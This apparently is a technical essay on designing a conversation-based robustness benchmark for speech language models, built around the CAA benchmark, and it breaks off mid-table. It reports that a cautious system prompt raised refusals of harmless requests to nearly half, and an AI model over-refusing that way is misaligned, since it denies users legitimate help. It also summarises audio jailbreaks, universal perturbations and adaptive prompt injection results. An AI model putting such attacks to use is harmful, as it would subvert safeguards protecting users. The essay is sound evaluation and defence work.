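# Designing a conversation-based benchmark for the adversarial robustness of speech language models

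## Speech language models and how a robustness benchmark tests them

A speech language model is a language model that accepts speech as input and replies in text or speech. These models answer customer-service calls and run the voice modes of chatbots. People speak to them over traffic noise and bad phone lines, sometimes angrily or jokingly, and a few deliberately choose words or sounds to make the model fail. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs used to measure how well a model replies under such conditions. For a conversation-based benchmark, the designers turn lines of dialogue into speech with a synthetic voice and alter the words, tone or background sound. They then compare the model's replies to the altered and unaltered versions.

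*Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2024) introduced one such benchmark, Chat-Audio Attacks (CAA), built from 360 short English lines. The models tested are now old, but building CAA involved most of the decisions that any designer of such a benchmark has to make.

### From sound wave to reply

A computer stores speech as a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the changing air pressure at the microphone. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. At 16,000 per second (16 kHz), a three-second sentence becomes 48,000 numbers. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. A 16 kHz file therefore carries sound up to 8,000 Hz, which covers most of what matters in speech. Telephone audio sampled at 8 kHz stops at 4,000 Hz, which makes "s" and "f" harder to tell apart.

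Speech encoders expect a particular sampling rate, often 16 kHz, so software first resamples the incoming file to that rate. When lowering the rate, the software should first filter out frequencies above half the new rate. Otherwise, they appear as lower frequencies that weren't in the original sound. For example, a 9,000 Hz tone becomes a 7,000 Hz tone in a 16 kHz file. The signal that reaches the encoder can therefore differ from the file on disk, and with a commercial model, the conversion may happen on the company's servers, where the benchmark designer can't inspect it.

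The next step varies by model, but *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement. A speech encoder compresses the audio into a shorter sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture phonetic and acoustic detail. An adapter (in that paper's model, 12 transformer layers with about 122 million parameters) turns these into more text-like vectors of the same size as the ones the language model uses for words. The language model can then process speech and text in one sequence. It generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step.

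A spoken reply needs a further stage. LLaMA-Omni also generates codes that stand for short stretches of speech, and a last component turns the codes into sound (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *WavBench*).

### Transcribing first or passing the speech in directly

Many voice products use a cascade, a chain of three programs: a recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, a text-only language model composes an answer, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. The language model has no speech encoder, so it works only from the transcript. According to *AuRA* (2026), a paper on adding speech understanding to text models, cascades remain practical because they reuse mature recognisers, though the transcript becomes a bottleneck. *Voxtral 3*, a current product from the French AI company Mistral, runs separate speech-to-text and text-to-speech models in one streaming pipeline, with a reasoning step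 between them.

A cascade loses everything that the transcript omits. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on real-time voice systems, points out that emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence a language model that receives only text. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who says "My life is a mess" in an exhausted voice. The words alone could be a joke about an untidy flat. Recognition errors also cause losses, because the language model has no audio to check when the recogniser writes the wrong word.

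Systems that pass speech features directly to the language model avoid the bottleneck in principle. It is less clear that they benefit in practice, and the most careful comparison so far is discouraging. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) paired each of three open speech language models with a cascade built around the same underlying language model, so that differences in their answers would reflect how they handled audio rather than how well they reasoned. A fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no matched cascade and served as a looser comparison.

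The hypothesis under test has a simple mathematical form. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer, and let $I$ denote mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

For a trivia question, the audio adds almost no useful information to the words, so the two kinds of system should give the same answers and make the same mistakes. For sarcasm or emotion, the audio should add a lot, and direct access to it should help.

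On news topics, the speech language model Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its twin cascade. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. They also shared mishearings. In one question, both heard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. On emotion recognition, where the direct models should have had the advantage, the three open direct models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. A strong cascade that received only words scored 51.8%, though it used a different language model, which may explain part of the gap.

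Billa also found that pitch and loudness were still recoverable from the final layers of two of the models. Yet erasing them from Ultravox lowered accuracy on the emotion task by only 3.1 points, while erasing the information about text lowered it to zero. So even a direct system can make little use of the speaker's tone, though it receives it. Noise widened the gap between the strong cascade and the direct models. With a babble of other voices as powerful as the speech itself, the cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the tasks that need only words, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them, sentiment and commonsense questions.

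I would not stretch these results to every current product.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have come out since. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026; The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* covers its gains over its predecessor. GPT-Live followed in July. It listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI opened it to developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Ouyang and Jaganathan announced Google's two counterparts the same month in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (2026). ElevenLabs, a voice company that used to chain separate models, now sells a single speech-to-speech model that competes with xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, according to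 Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*. Other recent models listed by Li and colleagues include Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio-2.

Recognisers have improved too. In Mistral's own tests across 45 languages, its larger recogniser got about 4% of words wrong, compared with 15 to 16% for Whisper large-v3, the recogniser in Billa's strong cascade. The tests don't show how well it works in noisy rooms, but they suggest that cascades are also improving, and a benchmark should include one for comparison.

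### What adversarial robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as it should when someone has chosen the input to make it fail. The choice is what separates it from robustness in general. Write $L(a)$ for the damage that an alteration $a$ does to the reply. Ordinary robustness concerns the average damage over the alterations that everyday use produces, and adversarial robustness concerns the worst damage within the set $S$ of alterations open to an attacker:

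$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}[L(a)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{a \in S} L(a).$$

A model can do well on the average and badly on the maximum, because an attacker needs only one alteration that works.

Speech can be disturbed by accident, as when a lorry passes, the line drops for a fraction of a second, or the caller has an accent that was rare in the training data. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, simulated such calls to shops, airlines and telephone companies. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38% under realistic conditions, which also included interruptions. Accents did the most harm, but the effect was very uneven, as xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean-audio performance and Google's lost almost none. These scores are already dated. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended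 Thinking* (2026) reports Google's figure of 68.6% for its newer model, without a breakdown by audio condition.

Some alterations are deliberate but not aimed at a particular model. The designer swaps a word, reverses the tone or adds a noise, and plays the same file to every model. CAA consists of alterations like these. In an attack computed against one model, the attacker uses that model's responses or internal calculations to search for a change in the waveform that makes the model fail.

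Computed attacks came first, and researchers adapted them from image recognition. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner used a speech recogniser's training objective to find small changes to a recording that made the recogniser transcribe a phrase they chose. Yang and colleagues objected that such attacks are specific to one model, and proposed "universal" attacks for conversation. They count slips of the tongue and street noise among these.

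Those examples show that CAA's alterations are close to accidental disturbances. Nobody searched for the synonym or noise that would do the most damage, so the results estimate a model's average performance over a few plausible alterations. A poor score still shows that a model is vulnerable, since it would do at least as badly in the worst case, but a good score doesn't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker.

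### How CAA is put together

Each of CAA's 360 items has four parts: an original recording, a transcript with any accompanying labels, a clean rendering, and a set of altered renderings. The lines are television dialogue and sentences read aloud by volunteers, with 120 taken from each of three public collections. The clean rendering is an unaltered reading of the transcript by Microsoft's synthetic voice. Yang and colleagues used it as the baseline because some original recordings were too fast, strongly accented or unclear.

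One of their examples is the line "They didn't take any of my suggestions". Suppose that it belongs to the third of the items with emotion labels, and that its label is anger. The model under test would then receive six files, one at a time:

| Version | What the model receives | Files of this type in CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rendering | The line in an angry voice | 360 |
| Changed words | "They didn't take any of my recommendations!" in an angry voice | 360 |
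| Opposite tone | The original words in a happy voice | 120 |
| Opposite music | The clean rendering over cheerful music | 120 |
| Audible noise | The clean rendering with, for instance, car horns | 360 |
| Inaudible noise | The clean rendering with a tone at 15 Hz or 22,000 Hz | 360 |

The two emotional versions form one attack category, which makes four categories in all: content, emotion, explicit (audible) noise and implicit (inaudible) noise.

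The 1,680 files include 360 clean renderings, so 1,320 are altered. Only the 120 items with emotion labels have all four types of attack, with five altered files each. The other 240 items have three altered files each and no emotional version ($120 \times 5 + 240 \times 3 = 1{,}320$). The paper's table of counts shows this, but its introduction calls all 1,680 files "adversarial audio samples" and describes every set as containing all four types of attack. A model's score under emotional attack is based on 120 lines from one sitcom, while its score under changed words is based on all 360 lines, so a gap between the two may partly reflect which lines were easier to answer.

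Yang and colleagues tested SpeechGPT, SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One of their measures was a coherence rating, which scores from 1 to 5 how well a reply answers the original utterance. The rating has to capture changes like the one in GPT-4o's sample replies to "It just doesn't matter how I feel". GPT-4o responded with sympathy to the clean version, but when an ultrasonic tone was added, it apologised that it could not identify speakers from a voice sample.

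SpeechGPT answered the clean rendering of that same line by converting 28 inches to centimetres. The paper concludes that models which transcribe first are particularly fragile, and names SpeechGPT as the example. SpeechGPT's replies to clean audio averaged only 2.39 for coherence, so its low scores under noise are weak evidence against transcription as a design. In Billa's noise test, the cascade with a strong recogniser lost less accuracy than the direct models on sentiment and commonsense questions, which counts against that conclusion. However, the cascade also used a different language model from the direct models, so this test does not isolate the effect of transcription either.

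## Choosing attack categories and defining failure

Before making any audio, the designer should write down the claim that the finished benchmark will support. The claim starts with a threat model, a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For example, if a company calls its voice assistant "robust to noise" without saying how loud, and a tester makes it fail with a recording of a pneumatic drill, the company can reply that it meant quieter noise.

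### Writing down the claim

For a spoken benchmark, the claim has to state who alters the sound, what they can change, what they know about the model and which replies count as failures. Yang and colleagues don't set this out in one place, but CAA's methods imply roughly the following:

An attacker with no access to the model changes a few words, the tone of voice or the background sound of a clearly spoken English sentence, while keeping the words easy to hear. The model fails if its reply no longer answers the original sentence.

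What an attacker can change depends on who the attacker is. A caller trying to talk a bank's assistant out of its rules can play any sound, because nobody else is listening. Someone interfering with another person's call has to keep that person from noticing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) draws similar distinctions between attackers who can make only changes that no human could detect, those who can change anything as long as the content is preserved, and those who can submit anything that would pass as a real input. CAA's audible noises preserve the content, since Yang and colleagues set the volume so that the voice stayed clear. Its tones at 15 Hz and 22,000 Hz are supposed to go unnoticed.

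A perceptual budget turns "undetectable" into a number. Loud sounds hide quieter ones that are close to them in pitch and time, an effect called masking, and a mathematical model of hearing can estimate how much added sound each part of a recording would hide. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, define their budget this way. Write $\theta(f,k)$ for the masking threshold at moment $f$ and frequency band $k$, and $\delta(f,k)$ for what the attacker adds there. The attacker must satisfy

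$$|\delta(f,k)|^2 \le \eta^2\,\theta(f,k) \quad \text{for every } f \text{ and } k,$$

and the budget in decibels is $20\log_{10}\eta$. At 0 dB, the added sound may reach the estimated edge of audibility. At −20 dB, it may have only a hundredth of that power. The threshold comes from a formula, so a designer who claims that an alteration is inaudible should also play it to people.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access for partial knowledge and no-box access for an attacker who can't reach the model at all. CAA is close to the no-box case because its method for altering a file doesn't depend on any tested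 model's replies. Withstanding such a limited attacker is weak evidence of security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, recommends assuming at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

Making an attack can also require different access from using it. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied universal perturbations, each a single fixed addition that has the attacker's intended effect on many different inputs. Producing theirs required white-box access to the model, but anyone who could add sound to the input could then use the result. Describing such an attack as "black-box" because its user needs no access to the weights omits the most demanding requirement, the access needed to create it.

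Yang and colleagues use "universal" more loosely, for disturbances an attacker could prepare in advance and apply to any speech. CAA's word changes don't fit even that description, since replacing "suggestions" with a synonym only works in sentences that contain "suggestions".

The claim must also say what the attacker is trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if a classifier gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the label that the attacker chose. If $C$ is the classifier, $x'$ the altered input, $y$ the right label and $y^*$ the attacker's choice, the two conditions are

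$$C(x') \ne y \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(x') = y^*.$$

CAA's attacks are untargeted, but a line of conversation has no single right reply to use as $y$. The designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of alteration, whether a good reply would stay the same.

### When an unchanged reply is the failure

Invariance requires the reply to keep its meaning when the input is altered, while sensitivity requires it to change suitably. Most work on adversarial examples concerns models that react to changes they should ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that neural networks also ignore changes that matter. For almost any image, the researchers could alter the content that determined the correct label without changing the network's internal activity.

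The same failure is easy to produce in conversation. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than CAA, introduces a benchmark of lines that call for different replies depending on the speaker's voice. One is "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." If the speaker sounds happy, a good reply shares the pleasure and mentions the new shops. If the speaker sounds angry, a good reply acknowledges the annoyance and asks what worries them about the plan. If a model answers "How exciting!" both times, its consistency makes the second reply a bad one.

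An average score can hide this. Suppose that raters score each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suits the voice. The cheerful reply gets 5 for the happy version and 1 for the angry one, an average of 3. A bland reply that gets 3 both times has the same average. *ParaS2S* reports that the uneven pattern was common and explains why many models scored around 3. A stricter rule would take the lower score of the pair. Writing $q(r,v)$ for the suitability of reply $r$ to version $v$, the model passes if

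$$\min\{q(r_{\text{happy}},\text{happy}),\; q(r_{\text{angry}},\text{angry})\} \ge 4.$$

The cheerful model now scores 1 and the bland one 3, and both fail. The rule doesn't require the two replies to differ. "Oh, how do you feel about that?" might be acceptable in both cases, though slightly insensitive when the caller is shouting. The rule also doesn't reward a model whose replies change at random.

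The choice of line affects whether the test is fair. *ParaS2S* uses emotionally neutral wording, so that the voice alone shows how the speaker feels. CAA's "They didn't take any of my suggestions" already sounds like a complaint. Spoken happily, it could be sarcasm, relief or an odd performance by the synthetic voice, so it's hard to say which reply would be right.

Yang and colleagues recognise the problem with treating tone as an attack. They argue that a model shouldn't be praised when a mismatch between words and tone leaves its replies unaffected, because people readily notice sarcasm and passive aggression. They also decline to credit SpeechGPT with emotional sensitivity because its replies changed, since those replies were poor overall. I think both judgements are right, but CAA's scores don't reflect them. The coherence rating compares a reply with the written line, and another rating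 is higher when the reply resembles the one given to the clean rendering. GPT-4o's coherence fell only from 4.45 to 4.35 when the voice carried the opposite emotion, and the ratings can't show whether that was due to good judgement or indifference to tone.

An invariance rule can be badly misleading here. A cascade whose recogniser gets the words right would score very well on invariance simply because it discards the tone. In *ParaS2S*, a cascade that ignored tone scored 3.18 on average, compared with 3.40 for GPT-4o's audio model and 3.55 for Gemini. A system given the correct transcript and a label for the speaker's style scored 4.73, which suggests that the missing information would have helped a great deal. Those models are now old, and training one open model on the task raised its score from 2.35 to 4.38 in the same paper, so the scores reflect what the models had learned rather than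 a fixed limit.

More recently, *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether models can choose the reply that fits a speaker's emotion. A synthetic voice spoke 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions each, and a language model wrote a fitting reply to each version. Given one version and both replies, none of the 11 models tested chose correctly more than 55.2% of the time without a hint, where guessing would give 50%. Five listeners who checked samples were right between 62% and 100% of the time. Since people also make mistakes on this task, the designer should drop a pair if careful listeners can't agree on which reply belongs to which voice.

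### When the answer should stay the same

"Who is the president of the US?" has the same answer whether the speaker is cheerful or furious, so *ParaS2S* excludes such questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) is built around them. It presents spoken multiple-choice questions in seven accents across English, Chinese and Korean, with two voices and two orders of the answer options, for up to 28 versions of each question ($7 \times 2 \times 2$). Because the correct answer is the same in every version, any systematic difference between accents means that some speakers get worse answers.

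Both requirements can apply to the same reply. If an angry customer asks for the deadline for returning a kettle, the anger must not change the date given, but an apology may be welcome. The designer should score the reply's facts for invariance and its manner for sensitivity.

Failure is harder to define for speaker characteristics. *ParaS2S* expects a model to mention a parent or guardian when a child asks how to buy shares, which is sensible because the child may not be allowed to open an account. It also expects a model to suggest different gym clothes for male and female voices. That rests on a guess about what the speaker wants, and a designer concerned with bias could reasonably require the same suggestions for both. The claim needs to include a reason why each difference in voice should matter, or the benchmark may reward stereotyping.

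Invariance and sensitivity are also in some tension during training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that image classifiers can become robust to changes they ought to notice, although its experiments suggest that more varied training data may reduce both kinds of failure. If a benchmark rewards only steady replies, developers have an incentive to produce models that ignore the speaker's feelings.

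When an attack changes words, the model's reply should stay the same only if the meaning does. CAA's methods include replacing "didn't" with "doesn't", which can turn one past event into a habit. Advice about a colleague who didn't listen once might reasonably differ from advice about one who never listens. Dropping a "not" reverses the meaning, so the reply should change.

Background sound usually shouldn't change the model's reply, but there are exceptions. The model should mention a smoke alarm in the background of a question about recipes, and it should address the noise when a user asks "What's that noise?" The designer also has to decide how to score a reply that asks the user to repeat the question. This is a failure if human listeners can follow every word, but otherwise it is probably the best reply available.

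CAA's category of emotional attacks mixes these cases. When the voice changes from angry to happy, the speaker appears to feel something different. When cheerful music plays behind an angry voice, the music may just come from the speaker's surroundings, such as a café. I would test for sensitivity in the first case and invariance in the second, and report the results separately.

Inaudible sound is simpler because if the speaker can't hear it, it can't be part of what they meant, so the reply should stay the same. The control is to check that the tone is still inaudible after software converts the file to the model's sampling rate.

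Under conversational pressure, in which a user keeps insisting over several turns, a model should keep a correct answer when the user merely repeats an objection but change its answer when the user supplies good evidence.

Every invariance test also needs a repeat baseline, which measures how much the replies differ when the model receives the same clean rendering more than once. Many models choose their words partly at random, so without this baseline the designer could mistake ordinary variation for damage from the attack.

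### Fixed files and attackers who adapt

A public benchmark consists of files that its designers chose before they saw the model that someone will test next year. An adaptive attacker works in the other order. They look at the model and its defences, try something, observe the result and try again. The fixed files $F$ are only some of the alterations $S$ open to that attacker, so the damage $L_m$ that they do to a model $m$ can understate the worst case but never overstate it:

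$$\max_{a \in F} L_m(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} L_m(a).$$

The size of the gap is unknown and can differ between models, so a model that ranks first on the fixed files could rank last against an attacker who adapts to it.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing only one attempt per request can make a defence look more effective than it is. The study tested ten open models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules. When an attacker spoke an explicit jailbreak prompt and had one attempt per request, 17.6% of attempts succeeded, and a filter that screened incoming audio cut this to 0.4%. When the attacker could try 20 spoken variations of each request, the success rate was 45.8% without the filter and 44.1% with it.

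Research on text models supports the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50.0% of the time once the attacker could revise the instructions after seeing the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions and found that none was robust to strong adaptive attacks.

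Keeping some test files secret is worthwhile because it stops developers from training on them, but the attacks in those files still don't change in response to the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of risks in systems that predict their surroundings, classes any fixed alteration tested against a fixed defence as non-adaptive. It also warns against presenting resistance to random corruption as evidence of resistance to an adversary. Both points apply to CAA's scores.

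A model that degrades moderately under everyday noise can still fail almost completely under an optimised attack, meaning one computed against a particular model. With CAA's audible noises, Qwen2-Audio's coherence rating fell from 3.46 to between 2.31 and 2.78. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a universal perturbation silenced the same model on practically every recording. The two results can't be compared precisely, because Ma and colleagues asked for transcripts and CAA for conversation.

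Ma and colleagues also found that the result could depend on how the model chooses its output words, a setting most users never see. For another model, Granite-Speech, changing this procedure reduced the main attack's success rate from 98.5% to 46.0%. Anyone reporting such a test needs to record these settings along with the model's name.

The study by Shamsaie and Modarressi is closer to spoken conversation because it uses a full-duplex agent, which listens and speaks at the same time and so leaves its microphone open. The attacker had full access to the model's internals, knew about any defence, and could add only sound that stayed within the perceptual budget. The attacker forced a type of reply chosen in advance in 91.7% of trials against the undefended agent and in 8.3% of trials with the study's own defence. In simulated rooms, where echoes and other sounds interfered with the attack,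 the rates were 46.3% without the defence and 4.7% with it.

This is a much more demanding test than CAA's, but the same two people designed the agent's defence and ran the attacks on it. The 8.3% success rate is only for the attacks they tried, so a better attacker could succeed more often. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't rule that out because, by their estimate, it only covers added sound up to about −26 dB, roughly one four-hundredth of the power allowed in the main test. Until another group has tried to break the defence, I would treat the reduction as promising but unconfirmed.

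### Whether to add optimised attacks

CAA contains no optimised or safety-bypassing attacks. Yang and colleagues say they could not generate jailbreak samples, and they list white-box and black-box attacks on specific models as a gap. Feng and colleagues overlook this when they include CAA among benchmarks that test whether changes in sound affect a model's safety behaviour. CAA's designers also deliberately removed lines about sensitive topics.

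Filling the gap within the same benchmark has practical advantages. Developers are more likely to run one test than two, and a single package would make it harder for them to present good results under street noise as evidence of security. The new attacks could also reuse the existing dialogue lines and clean renderings.

I still think a separate track is better, mainly because the scores mean different things. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns that success rates aren't comparable across threat models or attacker goals. It makes little sense to average a 91.7% rate of forced replies, achieved with full access to the model, with a half-point loss in coherence under birdsong. For safety-bypassing attacks, the model should refuse the harmful request, but CAA's coherence rating could penalise it for failing to answer.

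The separate track would also need a query budget, a limit on how many times the attacker may try each request. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, so the designer should report results at several values of $N$ instead of relying on the formula. More attempts also take longer. In tests by Feng and colleagues, 20 spoken variations took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for the plain spoken request. That delay would matter to someone who wants to attack thousands of calls, though perhaps not to an attacker with one target.

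The track should also include harmless requests, because a model can resist every attack by refusing everything. Feng and colleagues found that a cautious system prompt reduced average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. For most voice products, refusing nearly half of harmless requests would be a worse problem than the attacks the prompt prevented.

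The other reason to keep the attack track separate is that its files are riskier to release. A recording with a changed synonym or an added car horn is of almost no use to an attacker, so the ordinary files can be public. An optimised recording, however, may work for anyone who plays it, even someone with no expertise. Feng and colleagues chose not to release optimised audio, automated attack software or reusable jailbreak tools. The organisers of an attack track could follow the same policy, publish the threat model, budgets and overall results, and tell affected developers before publication. Withholding this material makes the results harder to check, so a second team should be able to rerun the attacks under an agreement that restricts sharing.

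The table gives a failure rule for each category, with the separate track in the last row.

| Category | Expected response | The reply fails if it... | Required control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed words | Invariance, if the meaning is the same | Changes in meaning by more than the repeat baseline | Readers confirm that both sentences mean the same |
| Changed tone, personal remark | Sensitivity | Doesn't suit the voice in that rendering | Identical words; listeners agree on the tone and the fitting reply |
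| Changed tone, factual question | Invariance in facts; the manner may change | Gives a different fact or instruction | Identical words and a fixed answer key |
| Background sound or music | Invariance, unless the sound matters to the request | Answers something else, or asks for a repeat of words that listeners can follow | Listeners transcribe the mixed file; repeat baseline |
| Inaudible sound | Invariance | Changes in meaning by more than the repeat baseline | A check for audible traces after conversion to the model's sampling rate |
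| Conversational pressure | Invariance to insistence; sensitivity to evidence | Drops a correct answer without new evidence, or keeps a wrong one despite it | The same conversation without the pressure |
| Optimised or safety-bypassing attack | Invariance for harmless requests; refusal of harmful ones | Gives the attacker's chosen reply, goes silent or helps with a harmful request | Stated access and budgets; random noise of equal strength; harmless requests to measure over-refusal |

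## Choosing dialogues, transcripts and emotion labels

Each benchmark item starts as a recorded and transcribed line of dialogue. The line has to make sense without the rest of its conversation, or the model will reply poorly even to the clean rendering. If the test involves tone of voice, the designer also needs to know which emotion suits the words.

Yang and colleagues took CAA's lines from MELD, TVQA and Common Voice. MELD and TVQA come from scripted television, and Common Voice's volunteers read from a screen, so none of the three corpora contains spontaneous conversation. A designer who calls such material "real dialogue" can only mean that the recordings already existed.

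### CAA's three sources

*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) divides scenes from the American sitcom *Friends* into 1,433 dialogues with about 13,000 utterances. Three annotators chose one of seven labels for each utterance: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. CAA's 120 emotion-labeled lines come from MELD.

MELD's emotion labels are very uneven, with 6,436 neutral utterances but only 361 for disgust and 358 for fear. CAA uses the six labels other than neutral, and its table of counts doesn't break the 120 lines down by emotion. If the lines were sampled from those six labels in proportion to MELD, fear and disgust would get about six each, too few to draw conclusions about either. A designer who wants results for each emotion should set quotas, such as 20 lines per label.

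MELD takes its text and timings from subtitles, which sometimes put two speakers' lines in one time span. For example, "Chris says they're closing down the bar" and the reply "No way!" originally had the same start and end times. Poria and colleagues used alignment software to separate such lines. These errors matter less to a designer who replaces the original audio with synthetic speech. Anyone using the original clips should listen to all of them.

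*TVQA* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2018) tests whether software can answer questions about video. It contains 21,793 clips of 60 to 90 seconds from six American series: three sitcoms, two medical dramas and a crime series. The subtitles include characters' names, so a designer can see who said what before a chosen line, but there are no emotion labels. One of the sitcoms, *Friends*, supplies 5,337 of the clips. All of CAA's MELD lines also come from *Friends*, as do about 29 of its 120 TVQA lines if Yang and colleagues sampled in proportion to clips. The two sources are therefore not fully independent, and a designer who combines them should check for duplicates.

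Mozilla's Common Voice has the most reliable transcripts because its speakers read sentences that were already written. Other volunteers compare each clip with its sentence, and the clip counts as valid if two of them approve it before two reject it (Ardila, Branson et al., 2019). In 2019, the English part already had 39,577 voices and 1,087 hours of speech. However, the speakers aren't talking to anyone. For languages with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, the project takes its initial sentences from Wikipedia, and it is hard to say what a good reply would be to a sentence such as "The river joins the Danube south of the city."

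### Alternatives with less acting

IEMOCAP is closer to ordinary conversation. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded ten actors in pairs, both performing scripts and improvising. The University of Southern California's release page, *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, puts the total at about 12 hours. Its conversations average 49 utterances, compared with about 10 in MELD, and its utterances are twice as long, so it is useful for tests that need context. It couldn't replace MELD in CAA, though, because Poria and colleagues counted only two utterances labelled as disgust.

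MSP-Podcast contains speech that wasn't acted for the corpus. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025), which summarizes a ten-year project, describes over 400 hours of podcast recordings, with human transcripts and at least five emotion ratings for every utterance. Version 2.0 has 267,905 utterances from 3,641 speakers, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). Podcast speakers know they have an audience, so this isn't private conversation. The corpus also supplies separate utterances.

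For longer dialogues, *Multimodal Signal Processing (MSP) Conversation corpus* (Martinez-Lucas, Abdelwahab and Busso) provides 74 podcast conversations of 10 to 20 minutes each. Annotators continuously rated how active, positive and dominant each speaker sounded, so a designer who needs labels such as "anger" would have to collect them separately.

*PAREDA* is a small corpus of unscripted discussion in Australian, Indian and Chinese English. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded 3.9 hours of researchers summarising papers and answering questions about them, then corrected machine transcripts by hand. When a second person independently corrected ten of these transcripts, the two versions differed by a WER of 2.77%, so spontaneous speech can be transcribed reliably. But the corpus has no emotion labels and contains a lot of jargon. The smallest Whisper model got 45.8% of the technical terms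 wrong, compared with 7.6% of grammatical words.

| Corpus | Type of speech | Context around a line | Transcript | Emotion labels | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | Acted from scripts | About 10 utterances per dialogue | Subtitles | Seven; three annotators | 260 speakers in the training portion |
| TVQA | Acted from scripts | Clips of 60 to 90 seconds | Subtitles with characters' names | None | Casts of six series |
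| Common Voice | Read aloud | None | Written before the recording | None | 39,577 in English by 2019 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted, partly improvised | About 49 utterances per conversation | Transcripts aligned with the audio | Nine; at least three annotators | 10 actors |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | Separate utterances | Human transcripts | Nine; at least five annotators | 3,641 speakers |
| PAREDA | Unscripted research discussion | Sessions of up to five minutes | Machine transcripts corrected by hand | None | Three speakers |

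The number of voices in a dataset matters only if the designer keeps the original recordings. CAA replaces them with synthetic speech, so it does not benefit from Common Voice's thousands of accents.

Licences can rule out a corpus that otherwise fits. Common Voice has a CC0 licence, which lets anyone alter and republish the material. MSP-Podcast's recordings have Creative Commons licences that permit distribution, but according to VoxKitchen's *MSP-Podcast*, an undated third-party guide, an institution must sign an academic agreement to get the corpus. A company should check whether it qualifies, and anyone who plans to publish altered versions should ask first.

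The right to use television dialogue is less certain. Poria and colleagues consulted a legal office, which advised that distributing very short clips was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends on the circumstances. The advice concerned their research corpus and may not cover a commercial benchmark. Re-recording a line with a synthetic voice removes the actor's performance but not the scriptwriter's words.

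### What CAA's selection rules remove

Yang and colleagues selected the lines by hand, using seven criteria. These invented lines show what each one removes:

| Criterion | A line that fails | Why it would be a poor item |
|---|---|---|
| English only | "Mi hermana llega mañana por la noche." | The model might answer in Spanish or translate |
| No sensitive topics, such as sex, drugs or religion | "My cousin went to prison for selling cocaine." | A safety refusal could look like damage from noise |
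| At least six words | "I'm really tired today." | There is little to respond to |
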